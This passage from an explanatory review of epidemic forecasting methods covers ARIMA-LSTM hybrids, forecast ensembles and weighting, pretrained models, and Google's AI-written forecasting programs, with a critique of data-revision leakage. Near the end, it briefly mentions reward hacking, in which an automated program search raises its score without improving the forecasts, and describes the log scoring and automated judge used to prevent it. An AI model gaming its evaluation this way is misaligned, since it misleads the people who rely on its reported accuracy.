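The hybrid's RMSE for cases was only 1.3% lower than ARIMA's, and a Diebold–Mariano test, which checks whether two models' errors differ by more than chance would explain, showed no significant difference. The same test favoured the hybrid for deaths, although its MAPE was worse than ARIMA's. The LSTM alone was the worst of the three models on every series.

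The gain was small partly because the ARIMA model's residuals for cases showed no significant correlation from one day to the next, leaving the LSTM little to learn from them.

The study's discussion contradicts its tables. The discussion reports a MAPE of 10.58% for cases and 2.63% for deaths for the hybrid, and it describes the LSTM as more accurate than ARIMA. The tables are more reliable because they are more detailed and consistent with each other.

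The study has no naive baseline, which matters because its forecasts were probably for the next day. The ARIMA model for cases used four rounds of differencing, so a single forecast from 10 August would have followed a cubic curve and probably gone far wrong within 39 days. The published R² gives a rough substitute for a baseline, since it implies that daily cases had a standard deviation of about 1,900 in the test period. A constant forecast equal to the period's average would therefore have had an RMSE only 20% higher than the hybrid's.

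Afzali, Adegoke and colleagues (2021), in *Hybrid VAR-LSTM Networks Modeling and Forecasting COVID-19 Data in Canada*, connected the two models differently. They fitted a VAR to confirmed cases, deaths and recoveries and trained the LSTM on its fitted values, a cleaned-up copy of the data. The series were Canada's running totals from 22 January to 29 August 2020, differenced twice. The first 80%, up to 15 July, served as training data.

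| Model | RMSE | Percentage measure |
|---|---|---|
| VAR | 254.81 | MAPE of 10.36% |
| VAR-LSTM hybrid | 985.66 | "accuracy" of 93.07% |

If accuracy means 100% minus the MAPE, the hybrid had a smaller percentage error than the VAR but almost four times its RMSE, so the two models were probably scored on different quantities. Both RMSEs are too small to be errors in cumulative cases, which were above 100,000 by then, because an average error of 7% would be more than 7,000 cases. The published numbers aren't enough to tell whether the LSTM improved on the VAR.

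Afzali and colleagues conclude that the hybrid beat a plain LSTM. They also plotted forecasts from ARIMA, exponential smoothing and a simple neural network, but they give no error figures for these models and include no naive baseline. *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research*, a set of guidelines from 2020, recommends comparing a model with such a baseline and suggests using an autoregression with a one-week lag.

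Tangseefa, Pumpaibool and colleagues (2025), in *Forecast COVID-19 Epidemics by Strengthening Deep Learning Models with Time Series Analysis*, gave LSTM and GRU networks the series' autocorrelations at lags of one to seven days as extra inputs. The best version had a median MAPE of 1.67% for confirmed cases in 12 countries, but the targets were running totals, and they compared their models only with plain LSTM and GRU networks.

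Any gain from a hybrid is unlikely to carry over fully to a new wave. Weekday reporting patterns may persist, but other residuals depend on the phase of the wave. An LSTM trained mostly on growth, when linear models forecast too few cases, may learn to raise their forecasts and still do so at the peak, when it should lower them. Forecasts beyond the training period can miss by months. With their Canadian model, Afzali and colleagues expected a peak around 15 September 2020, but Canada's second wave did not peak until January 2021.

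### Adding the epidemic curve to a linear model

Gibson, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation*, adjust the finished forecast, not the model, for the falling number of susceptible people. They multiply each forecast by a factor that shrinks as the predicted counts add up:

adjusted forecast for week h = F(h) × e^(−θ × [F(1) + F(2) + … + F(h)])

F is the original forecast, and θ sets how quickly the number of susceptible people falls. Suppose there are 1,000 admissions a week, the original model forecasts growth of 20% a week, and θ is 0.0001.

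| Weeks ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 1,200 | 1,440 | 1,728 | 2,074 |
| Adjusted forecast | 1,064 | 1,106 | 1,116 | 1,089 |

The adjusted forecast peaks in the third week. Gibson and colleagues estimate θ as the value that would have most reduced the model's past forecast errors. In their simulated example, θ stays at zero until growth in the first wave begins to slow, so the method does not improve forecasts early in a new epidemic.

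The adjustment was tested on forecasts of hospital admissions in US states, for COVID-19 from October 2020 to September 2023 and for influenza from January 2022 to May 2023. The table shows how much the adjustment lowered the MAE of an ARIMA model.

| Forecasts | COVID-19 | Influenza |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.0% | 17.6% |
| One week ahead | 3.9% | 7.7% |
| Four weeks ahead | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Largest wave only | 19.0% | 23.9% |

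This is a fairer test than the two hybrid studies because it compares the same ARIMA model with and without the extra term, over several waves. The results for the largest waves are the least reliable, because Gibson and colleagues chose those periods after the waves had happened, and the adjustment can only lower a forecast, which helps in any period that contains a peak and a decline. They also used final instead of preliminary counts. When they applied the same adjustment to the US hub ensemble's archived real-time forecasts, the WIS fell by 5.2% overall.

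### Why combining forecasts helps

If one model forecasts 900 cases, another forecasts 1,300 and 1,000 occur, their errors are −100 and +300. The average forecast, 1,100, misses by only 100. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, and the average can't have a larger squared error than the models have on average. For the mean of several forecasts,

squared error of the mean = average squared error of the models − average squared distance of the models from their mean

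In the example, this is 50,000 − 40,000 = 10,000, or 100². The formula suggests that an ensemble should benefit when its members are accurate but disagree.

Most epidemic models make similar mistakes, however, because they learn from the same counts and miss the same new variant. If n models have equally large errors, and the correlation between any two models' errors is ρ, the typical error of their average is √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n) times that of a single model:

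| Number of models | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors (ρ = 0) | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Correlated errors (ρ = 0.5) | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.73 |

With correlated errors, most of the gain comes from the first four models. However many models join, the error never falls below 0.71.

Some ways of combining forecasts also widen the intervals. Suppose one forecaster's 80% interval is 800 to 1,200 cases and another's is 1,400 to 1,800. Averaging the endpoints gives 1,100 to 1,500, which is no wider than either interval despite the disagreement. Mixing the two probability distributions with equal weight gives about 870 to 1,730 if both are normal. The forecast hubs' median ensembles work more like the first method, so they can still be overconfident when most teams are.

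### How many models, and with what weights?

Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, measured the effect of ensemble size using real-time forecasts from the European hub. The forecasts were made on 52 weekly dates from March 2021 to March 2022, for cases and deaths in Germany, Poland, the Czech Republic, the United Kingdom and France. For each ensemble size, they scored the median forecast of the possible combinations of models that were available often enough, with each combination scored separately.

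With few exceptions, combinations of four or more models beat the last-value baseline. Accuracy usually improved most as ensembles grew from two to four models, consistent with the correlated row of the table, and improved little or not at all after that. Larger ensembles also differed less from each other in accuracy, so the choice of members mattered less.

Disagreement between the models did not clearly make the ensembles more accurate. Ensembles that mixed mechanistic and statistical models did about as well as ensembles with only one type, and a numerical measure of disagreement showed no clear relation to accuracy. The formula above may not apply here because it concerns the mean and the squared error, while the study mostly used the median and the WIS. A model can also disagree with the others because it is less accurate, and its errors then offset the benefit of disagreement.

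Becker and colleagues then tested combining only the 3, 5, 8 or 10 models with the best scores over the four weeks before each forecast date, with or without giving the better-scoring ones more weight. Averaged over the countries, these combinations scored about the same as the plain median of all the models, and for deaths they were often worse. The only clear and consistent gain was for cases in Poland. The researchers recommend collecting about four to six models and taking their unweighted median.

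Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle. In theory, good weights should beat equal ones, but forecasters have to estimate the weights from a few past errors, and mistakes in those estimates can add more error than the weighting removes. Estimating weights is harder in epidemics because the best model keeps changing, as it did in the Virginia system. None of the models in the European pool was clearly poor throughout the year, so selection might still help in a pool that contains some bad ones.

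*Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting* (Karami, Redondo Anton and colleagues, 2026) tested faster-changing weights. It borrowed algorithms for the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler facing slot machines with unknown payouts must divide plays between the machine that has paid best and the others. One of these algorithms, EXP3, makes each model's weight proportional to e^(−ηL), where L is the model's accumulated error and η sets how quickly the weights react. With η = 0.5, two models with accumulated errors of 2 and 4 get weights of 73% and 27%.

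Karami and colleagues forecast daily US cases in three waves between June 2020 and October 2021. Their pool of ten models included SIR and SEIR models, ARIMA and simple exponential smoothing, which has no trend term. For each wave, they used two ways of choosing the training data and two horizons for each way, giving 12 settings.

| Method | Mean WIS | Coverage of 95% intervals | Mean width of 95% intervals | Settings where it beat the naive forecast |
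|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXP3, stochastic version | 24,439 | 91% | 204,000 | 6 of 12 |
| EXP3, deterministic version | 24,773 | 82% | 132,000 | 7 of 12 |
| Weights from inverse WIS | 24,915 | 76% | 117,000 | 8 of 12 |
| Simple exponential smoothing | 25,152 | 53% | 54,000 | 7 of 12 |
| Unweighted ensemble | 25,381 | 76% | 116,000 | 7 of 12 |
| Naive forecast | 26,450 | 74% | 100,000 | – |

The best adaptive method had a mean weighted interval score (WIS) 7.6% lower than the naive forecast's and 3.7% lower than the unweighted ensemble's, but it beat each of them in only half of the settings. Its better score came largely from wider intervals, since its RMSE was slightly higher than the naive forecast's. Changing η alone shifted the deterministic version's mean WIS between 24,008 and 25,447, a larger difference than that between the best adaptive method and the unweighted ensemble.

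A single time-series model had the lowest WIS in nine of the 12 settings: simple exponential smoothing in five, Holt's method in three and ARIMA in one. Nobody could have known in advance which one to use. The weights were based on each model's fit to its training window, not on its past forecasts, and this can reward overfitting. Karami and colleagues used finalised counts, so real-time weights would have been less reliable. The phase-weighted ensemble from Virginia had a similar aim and also made only a small average difference.

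In recent seasons, an ensemble has been a safe choice but not always the best one. For influenza admissions in 2025–26, CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) ranks the official ensemble seventh of 39 models. The ensemble was one of 12 models that beat the last-value baseline in every jurisdiction, but its intervals missed the rise in late December and the fall in mid-January. *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* (Schienle, 2026) reports that the ensemble was among the best approaches but did not consistently beat individual models. Most of those models beat simple benchmarks, but many forecast the peak too early.

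### Pretrained networks and language models

Pretraining makes up for a short local history by first training a network on many other series. In *Toward AI foundation models for epidemics*, Lau, Metcalf and colleagues (2026) ask whether one such model could learn what infectious diseases have in common, so that forecasters could adapt it to a new pathogen with very little data.

Chronos, a pretrained model from Amazon, forecasts a series of numbers much as a language model predicts the next word. It rescales the series, sorts the values into a fixed set of bins and uses a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, to predict the next bin. It can forecast new series without further training. Other systems start from a language model trained on text and add layers that convert numbers into its inputs and its outputs back into numbers.

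Converting counts into symbols can lose information. If each bin is 5% wide, 10,000 and 10,300 cases may fall into the same bin, which would hide 3% weekly growth. Consistent with this, *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting* found language-model methods less accurate than numerical networks for influenza in US regions. Pretraining helped most at three and four weeks ahead, especially when the pretraining data came from a related series such as influenza admissions. A model that merged several pretrained networks did best. But all 17 models were deep-learning systems, so the comparison doesn't show whether any of them was better than an autoregression.

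*SpatialEpiBench* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2026) used 11 epidemic data sets to test models that include data from neighbouring places, moving the forecast date forward as a real forecaster would. Most of the models struggled to beat a simple baseline. They failed to anticipate outbreaks and made little use of the geographic information.

Pretrained models also need a test period that begins after their training data end. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models as versatile predictive engines for notifiable infectious diseases*, compared a fine-tuned language model with ARIMA, an LSTM and four other models on monthly Chinese disease counts from 2009 to February 2025. Alibaba released the underlying model, Qwen-2.5-3B, in September 2024, so only the last few months of counts are certain to be new to it. A good score on earlier months could partly reflect information about those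 epidemics in its training data.

Forecasters can also train a network on simulated epidemics. They run an SEIR model thousands of times with different transmission rates, lockdown dates and reporting delays, which produces far more peaks than any country has had. However, the network learns only the dynamics in the simulator. If every simulated epidemic ends because susceptible people run out, the network will forecast real ones as if they end that way too.

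In a small experiment, Afzali and colleagues simulated an epidemic as moving balls that infect each other on contact, trained an LSTM on the first 80% of the curve and forecast the rest. With 115 days of data, the network correctly predicted that the running total would flatten, with errors of around 100 cases. But the training and test days came from the same simulated epidemic, so the experiment does not show that a network trained on simulations can forecast a real one.

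### Forecasting programs written by AI

Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA) system uses a language model to write forecasting software, not to make the forecasts itself. The language model writes a program, the system scores the program's forecasts on past data, and the language model revises the promising versions. Repeating this many times produces a branching tree of programs, and the search concentrates on the branches with the best scores.

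*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) reports that 14 of the strategies generated by its system, ERA, beat the US hub's ensemble for COVID-19 hospital admissions over three forecast dates. Across the 2024–25 season, ERA's forecasts had a mean weighted interval score (WIS, where lower is better) of 25.9, 11% better than the ensemble's 29.1.

In *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, Bracher and Funk (2026) attribute almost all of that gain to revised data. The hub teams used the preliminary counts available each week, but ERA had the corrected ones. Bracher and Funk grouped the forecasts by how much officials later revised the latest count.

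| Later revision of the latest count | Share of state-weeks | ERA's WIS relative to the hub ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5% to 10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10% to 25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| more than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

The two were equally accurate where the counts hardly changed. The nine state-weeks with the largest revisions, out of 1,430, accounted for 20% of the total gain, and the forecasts dated 28 December 2024, during the holidays, accounted for 28%. ERA still matched an ensemble of expert teams, a strong result for machine-written programs.

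In a real-time test during the 2025–26 season, Google submitted its forecasts before the outcomes existed, so neither revised counts nor the language model's training data could have revealed them. Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) report in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* that an ensemble of the AI-written programs consistently matched or beat the official hub ensembles for influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). Bracher and Funk note that it topped the leader boards for all three. Shamsi (2026) reports in *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations* that it ranked first in CDC's influenza evaluation.

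Since the retrospective test, the system had changed from selecting a single program to combining several that used different methods. Martinson and colleagues also describe two safeguards. Scoring the programs on a logarithmic scale prevented reward hacking, in which a search improves the score without improving the forecasts. An automated judge checked that programs meant to follow a particular epidemiological theory did so.

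The system also handled RSV, despite little past data to learn from. But it has only one season of real-time results so far, and Bracher and Funk point out that the relative performance of forecasting models can change markedly over time.
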